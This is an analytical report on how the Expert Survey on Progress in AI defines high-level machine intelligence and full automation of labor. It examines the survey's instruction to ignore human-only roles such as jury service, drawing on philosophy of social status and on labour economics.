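# Jobs That Need a Human, and What They Mean for AI Automation Milestones

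## The automation milestones and the juror exception

Machines can take over most work once they do it well and cheaply enough. But some jobs require a human, and better machines would not obviously change that. Jury service is the usual example. Courts draw jurors from citizens, so a computer would be ineligible however well it weighed evidence. Such jobs complicate one of the most quoted forecasts in artificial intelligence (AI), that of when machines will be able to do all human work.

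### Capability milestones and their dates

A capability milestone is a described level of performance that AI systems either have or have not reached. Many of the best-known estimated dates for such milestones come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The survey asks researchers who publish at top AI venues to estimate when AI will reach human-level capabilities, how fast progress will be and how good or bad the consequences may be, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

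Some milestones are narrow. Respondents to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) estimated when a machine could fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee, and when a two-legged robot could beat the fastest human runners over five kilometres of city streets. Other milestones cover all human work. For these, the description matters as much as the date, because two forecasters who picture different events can give dates decades apart even if they agree about the technology.

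People usually want dates because governments need time to prepare. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the paper on the first ESPAI, gives the example of self-driving vehicles, which might replace millions of driving jobs and would also require new infrastructure and laws. The Forecasting Research Institute puts monthly questions to a panel of AI scientists, economists and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). Its stated aim, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, is to supply the debate with precise predictions that policymakers can use. Grace argues more modestly, in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the ESPAI's methods, that a government deciding whether to rush a technology or regulate it already relies on some guess about the future, so it may as well have the guesses of many fairly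 well-informed people. She sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

An ESPAI date is also less definite than it looks in a headline. In the 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, half the respondents receive three probabilities (10, 50 and 90 percent) and, for each, name the year by which the milestone will have that chance of having arrived. The other half receive three future years and give the probability for each. The researchers fit a smooth curve, rising over time from zero towards certainty, to each person's three answers, then average the curves. The date newspapers repeat is the year in which the average curve crosses 50 percent, so it marks even odds for the group as a whole, and individual respondents' estimates may be much earlier or later.

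### Every task and every occupation

Two of the survey's milestones cover all human work. The first is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The word "unaided" excludes machines that do well only with human help. Respondents then read two instructions. One is to "ignore aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", with "being accepted as a jury member" as the only example. The other is "Think feasibility, not adoption."

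Full automation of labor (FAOL) is a similar milestone defined by occupations instead of tasks. An occupation is fully automatable once unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". AI Impacts explains that this means machines "could be built" to carry out any occupation better and at lower cost. The FAOL question includes the same instructions about human advantages and feasibility, though the one about human advantages says "occupations" instead of "tasks". It also uses the juror as its example. In 2023, 1,714 researchers answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question.

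The instruction to set human advantages aside is an exclusion clause, the part of a milestone's definition that specifies what respondents should disregard. Its scope can be read in more than one way. The clause has been there from the start, and it appears with the juror example in the 2016 survey wording on the AI Impacts wiki. Anyone who knows that survey only from the main text of the 2017 paper could easily miss it, because Grace, Salvatier and their co-authors printed the definition of HLMI there without the clause.

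ESPAI needs such a clause because its milestones cover "every" task or occupation, so a single job that only a human can hold would put them permanently out of reach unless the definition excluded it. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom did not have this problem. Its version of HLMI only had to match a typical human in most professions, so a few such jobs made no difference. Grace and colleagues started from that definition in 2016 and deliberately made it more demanding. The two wordings are easy to confuse, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, puts the older one next to ESPAI's figures.

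### Task and occupation, feasibility and adoption

A task is a piece of work with a recognisable result, such as mending a tap. An occupation is the whole role that someone fills. A school caretaker mends taps, unlocks the gates and orders light bulbs, and is also the person everyone rings when a pipe bursts on a Sunday. Being that person may be one more task, or it may be a part of the role that no list of tasks would capture. The same question comes up with almost every job that seems to need a human.

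People who forecast the automation of their own work soon encounter the distinction. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, split the job into tasks and estimated when AI would be able to do each one. One task was to rebuild the interactive web interface for an economic model. Another was to move a finished article from a word processor to the organisation's newsletter and website, which the researcher gave AI even odds of doing in full by mid-2028. A task counted as complete only if the researcher would want to use the result in practice. Even so, the researcher warned readers not to take the dates as a forecast of losing the job by early 2029.

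A former AI Impacts employee reports in *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* that Grace meant "task" in a broader, very general sense, so that any occupation, such as being a school caretaker or a surgeon, could count as one complicated task.

Feasibility is whether machines could do the work, and adoption is whether anyone lets them or pays for them to do it. A supermarket with enough self-service tills for all its customers may keep two staffed lanes open because some shoppers like to chat with the cashier. Automating the checkout is then feasible, but the shop has only partly adopted it. AI Impacts defines feasibility fairly exactly for its narrow milestones. A milestone counts as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could build the system in under a year if it chose to, and respondents should ignore whether it would choose to. For HLMI and FAOL,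 respondents have only a short instruction to think of feasibility.

Beliefs about AI's capabilities and about job losses are still correlated. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared US adults with the staff of Anthropic, the AI company that published the survey. Part of the purpose was to find out whether people who disagree about AI's economic effects disagree about how fast capabilities will grow or about what effects those capabilities will have. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of US workers. But in both groups, people who expected AI to be able to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. This suggests that many people who imagine AI being able to do a job also imagine it being given that job, though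 a correlation between opinions can't show that capability will lead to job losses.

The juror is hard to classify as a question of either feasibility or adoption. One could say that machines may well be able to do a juror's work, but the law doesn't allow it. One could also say that the work is to judge a fellow citizen as a peer, which no machine can do, so the obstacle is feasibility. An instruction to consider feasibility therefore helps only someone who has already chosen between these descriptions.

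### When one milestone entails another

One milestone entails another if nobody can reach the first without also reaching the second. For example, running a marathon entails running ten kilometres, but not the reverse.

Entailment puts a limit on dates. Nobody finishes the marathon before passing the ten-kilometre mark, and in the same way, if HLMI entails FAOL, then FAOL cannot arrive later than HLMI. For probabilities this means that in every year *t*

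P(FAOL by *t*) ≥ P(HLMI by *t*).

To be consistent, a forecaster who accepts the entailment and gives HLMI even odds by a certain year must give FAOL at least even odds by that year. This holds whatever the forecaster believes about the pace of AI.

The researchers who wrote the survey questions thought that HLMI entails FAOL, or nearly does. In the 2017 paper they called the two "logically similar". In the paper on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues reason that an occupation is naturally either a complex task or made up of tasks, so a world with HLMI would seem either to have FAOL already or to be close to it. The case is stronger on Grace's broad sense of "task", because the set of all tasks then includes every occupation and much else, which makes HLMI the harder milestone. The wording also slightly supports this view, since respondents to the HLMI question estimate when such machines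 will exist, whereas FAOL requires only machines that could be built.

To connect the two definitions, the argument assumes that every occupation is nothing more than a task or a set of tasks. This seems reasonable for truck driving or bookkeeping, but it is less obviously true of jobs where it matters who or what does the work.

### The jobs at issue and the puzzle they raise

The main cases differ in why they might need a human. Jurors, judges and elected officials exercise public authority over other people. Doctors, therapists and many other professionals may practise only with a licence, which is issued to a person. People watch athletes to see what a human body can do, and clergy perform rites that, in many traditions, count only if the right sort of person performs them. Care workers wash, feed and keep company with people who may want another human in the room. Some of these jobs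 employ millions, but jury service, the example AI Impacts chose, is hardly an occupation, since most jurors serve for a few days when summoned and then return to their own work.

A machine that did a job very well but cost more than a human worker would meet neither definition. To keep cost from confusing the issue, this report assumes from here on that machines meet the "more cheaply" condition. If a human still holds a job, the reason must then be something other than the machine's cost.

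Machines that can do every task may still be unable to fill every occupation, even though occupations consist of tasks. Suppose that HLMI has arrived, and machines follow testimony more closely than people do, remember all of it, apply the judge's directions correctly and argue patiently with anyone who disagrees. A jury of machines would still not be a lawful jury, so a court could not act on its verdict, however well reasoned, and the defendant would still need a trial.

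The steps in that argument cannot all be true. Perhaps "serving as a juror" is itself a task, in which case machines have not mastered every task and HLMI has not arrived. Perhaps it is not a task, and an occupation can involve more than its tasks. Or perhaps being human is one of the advantages that respondents are supposed to ignore, so the occupation counts as automatable in the survey even though courts still use human jurors. The researchers who answered the 2023 survey did not date the two milestones as if reaching one meant reaching the other. Their combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and FAOL a 50% chance only by 2116.

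## Four reasons a job may need a human

Whether the machine jury is a real exception depends on why the court needs humans. There are four possible reasons, though in conversation people tend to express all of them as "you need a person for that". A constitutive requirement means a machine's act would not count as the same act. A legal requirement comes from a law or licence, and a change in the law could end it. A preference for a human as such means people want a human to do the work even when a machine's output is as good or better. A performance-based objection is a doubt about the quality of the machine's work, and it fades once the machine performs well enough.

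### Acts that count only when the right person performs them

The usual theory behind the constitutive requirement comes from the philosopher John Searle. A knife cuts because of its shape and hardness, but a banknote buys groceries only because people accept it as money. Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, calls this kind of function a status function and illustrates it with a wall that a community builds around its homes. At first the wall keeps people out because it is hard to cross. Over time it decays into a line of stones that anyone could step over, but the line still keeps people out because they treat it as a boundary.

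Searle's formula for such rules is "X counts as Y in context C". A certain position counts as checkmate in chess, and a certain person counts as president in the United States. The status brings rights, duties and permissions, which Searle calls deontic powers. For a jury, X is a statement by sworn jurors, Y is a verdict and C is a criminal trial. If a machine printed the same statement, it would have no legal effect, even if the machine's reasoning were better than the jurors'.

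Some rules only regulate an activity that already exists, while constitutive rules, as Searle explains in *Human Social Reality and Language*, make up the activity itself. A rule that only licensed surgeons may operate is the first kind, since an unlicensed person can still remove an appendix. A legislature's rules are constitutive, because without them people could raise their hands in a room but could not pass a law. *Constitutive Rules, Language, and Ontology* traces the idea to earlier work by John Rawls and Elizabeth Anscombe, who pointed out that sending someone a piece of paper is "sending a bill" only where people buy and sell.

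Statuses also build on each other. In Searle's example, certain noises count as a sentence, the sentence counts as a promise, the promise counts as a contract, and the contract counts as getting married. If a status near the bottom requires a human, that requirement affects every status built on it. For example, if only a human senator's vote counts, machines cannot pass a law, however well they draft it.

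But Searle's formula does not require X to be human. He thinks money can take almost any physical form, as long as it is easy to recognise and hard to forge. The philosopher Barry Smith pointed out to him that some statuses have no physical X. A corporation comes into existence by declaration, and no building or group of people is the corporation. Searle accepted this and replied that what matters in such cases is the powers that the people involved hold. His theory thus explains how a machine's statement could match a jury's word for word and still not be a verdict. It leaves open whether people might one day agree to count it as one. Better machines might encourage them to, but the statement could not become a verdict without that agreement.

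Games have a special kind of constitutive rule. In *The Elements of Sport*, Suits (1973) sums up playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Players pursue a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, such as crossing a line before anyone else. The rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching that goal, and players accept them because doing so makes the game possible. A runner who cuts across the infield may cross the line first but has not won.

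In an earlier paper, *What Is a Game?*, Suits (1967) contrasts games with work, in which people look for the most efficient means available. This matters for automation, which usually replaces one means with a more efficient one. A faster way to move parcels improves a delivery business, but someone who carries the ball to the hole to save time is no longer playing golf. Like Searle's, this account does not mention humans. Engineers could organise a race for robots with its own forbidden shortcuts, although to be playing a game in Suits's sense, the robots would also have to knowingly accept the rules for the sake of the race. The account does explain why being faster doesn't entitle a robot to a place in an existing race between people.

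Suits noticed that rules and goals can be inseparable outside games too. He imagines wanting to save a sleeping colleague from a murderer without killing anyone. Shooting the murderer would save the colleague but would not achieve that goal. Similarly, someone may want a fellow human to decide a prisoner's sentence. A machine's sentence, however fair, would then fail to achieve part of what they want.

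### Laws, preferences and doubts

Some jobs need a human because the law requires one. A hospital that let an unlicensed machine perform surgery would break the law even if every patient recovered, though legislators could remove that obstacle by changing the law. Many of these laws exist for some other reason. Licensing, for example, began as a response to doubts about quality, since it is meant largely to keep incompetent people away from patients. The law may stay in force after those doubts are gone.

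A job may need a human because customers prefer one. Strad, a writer on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, asks whether anyone would still choose a human over an AI if the only difference were the customer's knowledge of who did the work. Strad thinks some people would, and suggests that they value another person's consciousness, shared human experience or particular identity. For instance, a therapist, unlike an AI, may have been through a crisis similar to the client's and can tell the client about it.

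The economist Daniel Susskind similarly distinguishes the outcome of work from the process. In *What Will Remain for People to Do?*, he suggests that people may prefer a human to do the work because they find the process beautiful, admire human achievement or want empathy. Some of these preferences have lasted even after machines became better at the task. According to *Why Swiss Watches and Taylor Swift Are AGI-Proof* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities), a ten-dollar quartz watch keeps far better time than a hand-assembled Patek Philippe that sold for 31 million dollars.

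Susskind treats moral reasons separately, because believing that a human ought to sentence a prisoner is more than a matter of taste. A better machine does not remove either a moral objection or a personal preference. But someone who prefers human barbers can let other people use a machine, while someone who thinks machine sentencing is wrong will probably want to stop it everywhere. Moral convictions are therefore more likely to become laws.

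### Three tests

One way to separate the reasons is to imagine a machine with identical output and ask whether anyone would still need a human. If not, the objection to using a machine was only about performance. "Output" here means something that can be described without mentioning who produced it, such as the words of a verdict, a time on a stopwatch or the condition of a patient's knee. Otherwise "made by a human" could be part of the output, and by definition no machine could match it.

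The repeal test is to imagine that legislators remove the relevant law. If the job would then no longer need a human, the requirement was legal. The test works well for licences but less well where the law creates the role. For example, if a legislature made machines eligible for jury service, people might disagree about whether the new body was a jury or a different institution with the same name.

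The disclosure test is to tell customers who did the work and see whether their judgment changes only then. If a parent notices a problem with a robot nanny before learning that it is a robot, its output was not identical to a human's. If the parent objects only after learning this, the objection is a preference for a human as such. A constitutive requirement applies whether or not anyone finds out. Suits observes that a golfer who lies about the score may receive the trophy but has not won the game. Likewise, a robot that passed undetected as a human sprinter would not have won the race.

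The absence of machine work from a market is weak evidence that buyers prefer human work, which is why the tests are worth running. *What Other Lines of Work are Safe from AI Automation?* (RogerDearnaley, 2024) asked readers of the forum LessWrong for jobs that would survive advanced AI. One reader suggested drawing for furries, fans of human-like animal characters, who commission art from each other and, in that reader's experience, do not value AI images. Another reader had posted furry illustrations that combined AI images with ten to fifteen hours of mostly traditional work each, and had described the process openly. The response was very positive until the site hosting them removed the pictures under its rule against AI art. In this case disclosure did not put people off, and the obstacle was a rule that the site could have dropped. However, one person's experience with partly AI-made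 pictures can't settle what most furries want.

The table applies the three tests to six jobs. Some answers are debatable, particularly for the juror and the senator, whose roles exist because of law.

| Job | Would the need survive identical output? | Would repeal end it? | Would disclosure change people's judgment? | Main reasons today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juror | Yes | Partly | For some defendants | Constitutive, legal, preference |
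| Priest | Yes, for many rites | No | For many worshippers | Constitutive, preference |
| Sprinter | Yes | No | For most spectators | Constitutive, preference |
| Senator | Yes | Partly | For many voters | Constitutive, legal, preference |
| Surgeon | Yes, while the licence rule lasts | Mostly | For some patients | Legal, performance, some preference |
| Nanny | For some parents | Mostly no | For some parents | Preference, performance |

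Each of the six jobs has more than one reason for needing a human, so removing one reason may not be enough to open the job to machines. If robot surgeons became so reliable that nobody doubted them, the licence rule would still bar them, and if legislators repealed it, a few patients might still want a human. A parent who worried that a robot nanny would drop the baby might see that it never does, and still want the child to spend the day with a person.

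The reasons may also apply to only part of a job. A priest may be essential to an hour-long rite but unnecessary for the parish accounts. The remainder is the rest of the job, outside the part that needs a human. Even a permanent human requirement does not protect the remainder from automation.

### Why doubts about quality are not an exception

Performance-based objections may delay the use of machines for years, but they are not exceptions to a capability milestone. Suppose a parent says that a machine cannot be a good nanny because it misses the early signs of illness. If the parent is right, machines do that task worse than humans, and HLMI has not arrived. If the parent is wrong, the machine is capable, and the mistake affects adoption. In neither case have machines mastered every task and still been unable to do the job.

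Susskind similarly argues that once machines outperform humans at every economically useful task, people who care only about outcomes have no moral reason left to object. He also considers the argument that humans should make important decisions because they can explain them. Doctors can explain part of a diagnosis from a textbook, he notes, but when pressed they often appeal to judgment or instinct. An AI might eventually give clearer explanations, and then anyone who wanted humans to decide for that reason should prefer the AI.

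The two kinds of objection can be hard to tell apart. RogerDearnaley reports that many people say they would never let an AI do high-stakes work for their family or pets. He thinks they mean it, but doubts that all of them have imagined an AI that is demonstrably as good as a human and much cheaper. A survey can separate the two kinds by asking people to suppose that such an AI exists.

Empathy is a harder case. Susskind distinguishes understanding what another person feels from feeling it too, and argues that machines have made great progress with understanding but none with feeling. A dying patient may want someone who really shares their distress, and a machine that felt nothing would not satisfy this wish even if it said and did all the same things. A machine that did feel something might satisfy it, in which case the patient wanted a companion with feelings, which until now only a human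 or an animal could be. How long this need for a human lasts depends on whether machines can be conscious and whether people would believe that they were, and observing machines' behavior may not settle either question.

### Is a job what it does or who may hold it?

Before electronic machines, "computer" was a job title for someone, usually a woman, who did calculations by hand, as NASA's *'Computer' Conducts Data Analysis* explains. Kathleen Wicker, who worked with one of the first electronic computers in the mid-1950s, recalled in an interview that she had hardly known what a computer was at the time: "I thought it was a woman," according to the National Women's History Museum's *Women and Computing*. Teams of human computers remained common until the 1980s, and some members learned to program the new machines, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Before Computers Were Machines, They Were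 Women* (2026).

Machines came to be called computers because they took over the work of human computers. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) described digital computers as machines meant to carry out any operation that a human computer could do by following fixed rules. An online Oxford English Dictionary entry, reproduced in Communications of the ACM, still includes a person who makes calculations as the second meaning of "computer", after the electronic device.

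If function defines an occupation, machines have automated the human computer's job about as completely as any in history. If an occupation is instead a position that only certain people may hold, nobody automated that job, and employers abolished it. This second definition sounds odd for computing, because nobody using a table of figures needed the figures to come from a person. It sounds much less odd for a president, since a machine could draft every order and make every decision and still not be president until people counted it as one. The same distinction applies in chess, where IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 but did not become world champion.

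Official statistics tend to define jobs by function. The international standard classification groups them by tasks and duties, according to Eurostat's *International standard classification of occupations (ISCO)* (2024). By that standard, a machine that could carry out all of a juror's duties would have automated the occupation, whether or not a court would let it serve. But this depends on how the duties are described. If they include judging a fellow citizen as a peer, the description already includes the juror's status.

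The history of the word "computer" can't settle this for other jobs. Turing thought it absurd to decide whether machines can think by surveying how people normally use the words, and the same caution applies to "juror" and "priest". People may start calling a machine a priest because it gives sermons, without accepting that its rites are valid. If occupations are functions, constitutive and legal requirements do not prevent FAOL, but if some occupations are statuses, machines could have every relevant ability and still be unable to fill them.

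### Lists of jobs that might last

Lists of automation-resistant jobs usually group them by what the work looks like, which mixes reasons that could last indefinitely with reasons that better machines would remove. RogerDearnaley's revised list has six categories: performers whom people pay to watch, work that customers pay much more to have a human do, feedback for AI systems, activities that people want to share with other people, status symbols such as a human maid, and services that use the human body, such as surrogate motherhood and blood donation.

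The second category is the most mixed, because it includes both jobs that people trust humans to do and jobs that the law reserves for humans. Its examples include doctors, lawyers, priests and nannies. RogerDearnaley expects demand for this category to fall, perhaps quickly. That is plausible where customers distrust machines, but it is no reason to think that a rite will become valid without a priest. A single legal reform could change the position of lawyers, whereas demand for human nannies depends on what parents want.

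Blood donors, also on the list, are needed because of a gap in technology, and synthetic blood with the same effects would end that need. Human feedback for AI is also useful mainly as long as it improves the results, and RogerDearnaley is unsure whether demand for it will grow or shrink.

Accountability causes similar confusion. *Modeling AI-driven occupational change over the next 10 years and beyond* predicts that work will last where someone must answer personally for factual accuracy, where customers value having a human for its own sake, and where a directly accountable person must make management decisions. "Accountable" could mean that a human has to catch the machine's mistakes, a need that would shrink as mistakes became rarer. It could also mean that the law requires a named person to take the blame, however rare mistakes are. The paper leaves out physical work in unpredictable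 places as an open question, which is reasonable because the obstacle there is whether robots can do it.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) sorts the roles left to humans by how hard the work is to automate and to verify. Some people take on the hidden risks of AI output, some direct projects whose path to the goal is unclear, and some are "meaning makers", who sell provenance and human connection. Machines that were reliably better at everything, including checking and directing, would remove most of the need for the first two groups. Only the meaning makers would clearly still be needed if a machine's output were identical to a person's.

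*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) contains the closest existing scheme to the four reasons. Its prompt instructs a language model to assess, for each part of a task, whether a human does it more effectively, whether legal or institutional reasons require a human, or whether the work loses its value if AI does it. This separates performance from the other reasons, but it groups a surgeon's licence with a juror's status, although repealing a rule might be enough to let AI replace the surgeon and not the juror.

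Susskind adds an economic reason that has nothing to do with being human. Even if machines are more productive at every task, leaving people idle may be wasteful, so people could specialise in the tasks where their disadvantage is smallest. His example is the footballer Lionel Messi, who should not give up football to knit even if he is the world's fastest knitter. But employers would choose people for this reason only where people cost no more than machines, and the assumption that machines work more cheaply already excludes those cases.

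Famous performers also appear on these lists because their fans want a particular individual, which is easy to mistake for wanting a human. A Taylor Swift fan would not accept a robot in her place, or another human singer of equal skill. Strad acknowledges that this kind of identity is not specific to humans, and points out that many people would choose their own pet over a human stranger.

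## What the survey clauses tell respondents to ignore

ESPAI deals with every kind of human requirement in one instruction to respondents, to "ignore aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous". The instruction already appears in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, so any ambiguity in it affects the forecasts from 2016, 2022 and 2023. For example, it is unclear whether machines have to be able to do a juror's work at all.

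### The juror's remainder

Respondents who ignore one aspect of a job must still consider the rest, and the job counts as automatable only once machines can do the rest better than people. The juror example fits this, since the designers chose being accepted as a juror rather than serving on a jury, and acceptance is over before any witness testifies.

A court summons a juror for a burglary trial, confirms that she is eligible and swears her in. She then hears the evidence, deliberates with the other jurors and votes. If respondents ignore her acceptance as a juror, the tasks in the second step remain.

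Testing whether a machine can do these things would not require a change in the law. Researchers could stage trials in which they knew who had committed the burglary, let the machine deliberate with eleven other mock jurors, and compare its verdicts with those of people. They could also check whether it disregarded the officer's remark. Real trials would be a worse test, because usually nobody knows for certain whether the jury was right.

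Two parts of the remainder, deciding and deliberating, are hard to separate from acceptance. "Deciding" can mean reaching a conclusion, which a machine can do without anyone's permission, or issuing a verdict that binds the court. Only an accepted juror can help issue a binding verdict, so it makes sense to ignore that power along with the acceptance. Deliberating includes persuading the other jurors, some of whom may dismiss a good argument because a machine made it. A respondent could treat this as an advantage of being human and ignore it, or decide that a juror who persuades nobody is bad at deliberating.

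### Three readings

The clause is somewhat ambiguous. The words about being human may describe "aspects", in which case respondents ignore only the parts of a job where being human helps. They may instead describe "tasks", in which case respondents ignore aspects of any task that favors humans. The clause would then not specify which aspects to ignore, though a natural guess is all of them.

On the aspect reading, machines must be able to do everything a juror does, but they need not be eligible to serve. On the whole-job reading, jury service is excluded, so it does not matter whether a machine can follow a trial. On a no-exclusion reading, machines would have to become lawful jurors, and the date of the milestone would depend on legislators as well as engineers. This last reading contradicts the instruction, but respondents could easily adopt it if they skim the question or forget the clause.

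The whole-job reading matters less for HLMI than for FAOL. For HLMI, "every task" includes weighing testimony whether or not juries count, because insurance investigators and journalists also have to decide which of two people is telling the truth. For FAOL, a respondent who drops whole occupations must decide which ones to drop, and could end up dropping every occupation that requires a licence.

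ESPAI's questions suggest that its designers did not want respondents to exclude every occupation that the law reserves for licensed people. In the 2022 questionnaire from AI Impacts, the FAOL group reads the clause and is then asked when four occupations, including surgeon, will be fully automatable. Asking about surgeons would make little sense if respondents were supposed to exclude them. In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues obtained an estimate of 2053 for surgeons, so respondents presumably considered the operations and ignored the licence.

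Under the no-exclusion reading, a respondent may answer "never" because they believe no country will ever seat a machine on a jury. Grace and colleagues kept such answers in the 2023 survey and entered them as 100 million years. In the 2022 survey, they had entered them as the latest year that any other respondent gave.

The aspect reading fits the words and the example best of the three. It also makes the survey question most useful, because a government planning for AI would want to know whether machines can weigh evidence even if it does not intend to let them do so in court. The choice of reading also affects whether HLMI entails FAOL.

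### What makes an advantage intrinsic

The clause would be useless without the word "intrinsically", because respondents could then ignore every part of a job that people do better than machines, and even a pocket calculator would count as HLMI.

But ESPAI does not define "intrinsic". In a strict sense, an advantage is intrinsic if it comes from the nature of the work and no change in the rules could remove it. The juror is a poor example of this, because the law restricts juries to humans and legislators could change it. In a looser sense, an advantage is intrinsic if people have it simply by being human, however well they do the work. The juror fits this sense much better, because courts would exclude a machine even if it followed the evidence more closely than the human jurors did.

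The looser sense is more practical for forecasters because they do not have to predict legislation. They ignore any law that bars machines from juries, so their forecast does not depend on whether legislators remove it.

Under the strict sense, the clause does not cover eligibility rules or licences, but the next instruction, to think of feasibility and not adoption, may cover them. That depends on whether respondents count legal permission as part of adoption, which ESPAI leaves them to decide. The Forecasting Research Institute was explicit about this in earlier questions for its panel, quoted in the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. The Institute told panelists to consider what AI could do, and named regulation and social norms as things that might prevent people from using it.

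It is less clear whether respondents should ignore customers' preferences for a human. A shopper who likes talking to a person gives the human salesperson an advantage unrelated to skill, which the looser sense seems to cover. But a respondent who takes the juror as a typical case may think only of formal eligibility and still count the shopper's preference.

Some human advantages are hard to classify without knowing what the work is for. Suppose a company pays people to taste new flavors of crisps. If it only wants to know which flavor will sell, a machine that predicted the tasters' scores exactly would do just as well, so the human advantage is only that people currently perform better. If it wants to print on the packet that nine out of ten people preferred the new flavor, it needs human tasters. The tasters do the same thing in both cases, so a respondent who knew only their job title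 could not tell whether to ignore the human advantage.

### The clause that drops out

Respondents to the FAOL question read the clause once, at the beginning. In the 2022 questionnaire, they then give three estimates for each of the four named occupations. They also name an existing occupation that they expect to be among the last to become automatable and give three estimates for it, so they have entered fifteen numbers before reaching FAOL itself.

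The clause is part of the earlier definition of "fully automatable", so it technically still applies to FAOL. But the sentence that restates the milestone omits it. Its only condition is that, whatever the occupation, someone could build machines to "carry out the task" to a higher standard and at lower cost than people. A respondent who relies on this sentence has no reason to ignore any aspect of an occupation. "The task" here also refers to a whole occupation, which supports Grace's broad sense of the word but makes it easier to forget that respondents may ignore some aspects.

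The question about the last occupation has a similar gap. It includes a reminder to consider feasibility, but none about human advantages. The omission is especially unfortunate here because respondents trying to name the last job a machine could do may well think of judges and priests.

The clause is easier for the HLMI group to follow because it appears directly above their question. The questionnaire also repeats it with the later questions about whether HLMI would speed up technological progress and whether its effects would be good or bad.

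Published accounts are uneven in the same way. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) quotes the clause with the HLMI results, but for FAOL it quotes only the restatement. Someone who read only that page could conclude that FAOL requires machines to be eligible for jury service and that HLMI does not. The journal paper on the 2023 survey prints the clause for both.

### Jobs with nothing left over

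The aspect reading works for jurors because they still have plenty of work to do after being accepted onto a jury. Other jobs leave much less. Suppose a hospital employs someone to sit with patients who would otherwise die alone. If respondents ignore the fact that the sitter is human, perhaps all that remains is to sit in the room and call a nurse when necessary. If the nurses already monitor the patient, there may be no work left.

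The problem is easier to see in symbols. Let *A* be the set of all aspects of a job, and *H* the aspects for which being human is an intrinsic advantage. The remainder *R* is everything in *A* that is not in *H*. On the aspect reading, the job is automatable when

for every aspect *a* in *R*, machines do *a* better and more cheaply than human workers.

If every aspect of the job belongs to *H*, then *R* is empty and the condition is automatically true, because there is no aspect in *R* at which a machine could fail. Logicians call this vacuous truth. In the same sense, "every patient in the ward has been vaccinated" is true when the ward has no patients.

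By this logic the sitter's job is fully automatable, and was so before computers existed. Few people would accept that, and it is hard to say what "better than a human" could mean when no tasks remain to compare. ESPAI gives no instruction for this case. A respondent could instead drop the job from the list, which amounts to using the whole-job reading for this one case. Or the respondent could decide that machines have failed to automate it, which would put FAOL permanently out of reach and defeat the purpose of the clause. Dropping the job seems most sensible, since the milestone is meant to measure what machines can do, and a job with no remaining tasks provides no information about that.

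The task that remains can also be so easy that the comparison becomes silly. If respondents ignore the requirement that a sprinter be human, the remaining task is to cover a hundred metres quickly, which a motorcycle already does better than a person.

Sometimes the parts of a job do not separate cleanly. Ignoring a senator's legal power to vote seems to leave the work of reading bills, questioning officials and bargaining with colleagues, but colleagues bargain with a senator largely because the senator has a vote to offer. A machine without a vote might understand every senator's interests perfectly and still fail to make a deal. To test its bargaining ability fairly, someone would have to imagine that it had a vote, which means granting it the status that the respondent was supposed to ignore.

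### What "better" means when the maker matters

Even where a remainder exists, people may disagree about whether a machine does it better. Suppose a customer values a hand-knitted jumper partly for its fit and warmth and partly because a person made it. Write *q* for the value of the fit and warmth, and *b* for the bonus that the customer gives to human work. Looking only at the jumper, the machine is better when

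*q*(machine) > *q*(human).

By the customer's full judgment, it is better only when

*q*(machine) > *q*(human) + *b*.

If *b* is large enough, the machine can lose the second comparison even if its jumper fits better and never unravels. A respondent who treats *b* as an intrinsic human advantage will ignore it and use the first comparison. One who believes the customer decides what "better" means will use the second, and may give a much later date or no date at all.

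The calculation assumes that the bonus is separate from the quality of the work, which is reasonable for a jumper but less so for a letter of condolence. Part of what makes an old neighbor's letter to a widow good is that he knew her husband and is sorry he died, even if a machine might write more gracefully. If we ignore that, we can still compare the prose, but the widow probably doesn't care much about it.

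ESPAI also leaves open whether the machine must outperform the average "human workers" or the best ones, and in many occupations the difference is large. Other surveys are more specific, and they deal with jobs that require a human, such as juror, in different ways.

### How other definitions handle human-only work

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) rewrote the clause in *Forecasting AI Progress*, which reports a survey run mainly in late 2019. Two of the team, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, had also worked on the first ESPAI. The survey defines human-level machine intelligence as the point when machines can collectively perform more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. The tasks are those in O\*NET, a database of US occupations. Respondents are to ignore any task that is "legally or culturally restricted to humans", with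 jury service as the example.

This wording resolves several of the difficulties. It excludes the whole task, so respondents don't have to work out what remains, and it mentions law directly instead of relying on "intrinsically". The drawback is that it excludes hearing evidence and deliberating too. "Culturally restricted" also has no obvious limit. Many parents would refuse to leave a baby with a robot, but it is hard to say how many would have to refuse for childcare to count as culturally restricted, or whether it would still count after the robots had proved safe.

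A less obvious weakness of the 90 percent threshold is that it applies to all tasks together, so the failures can be concentrated in a few occupations. If there were 1,000 occupations with 20 different tasks each, machines could fail at every task in 99 of them, perhaps including all of surgery and nursing. They would still pass, because they would have mastered 18,020 of the 20,000 tasks, or 90.1 percent.

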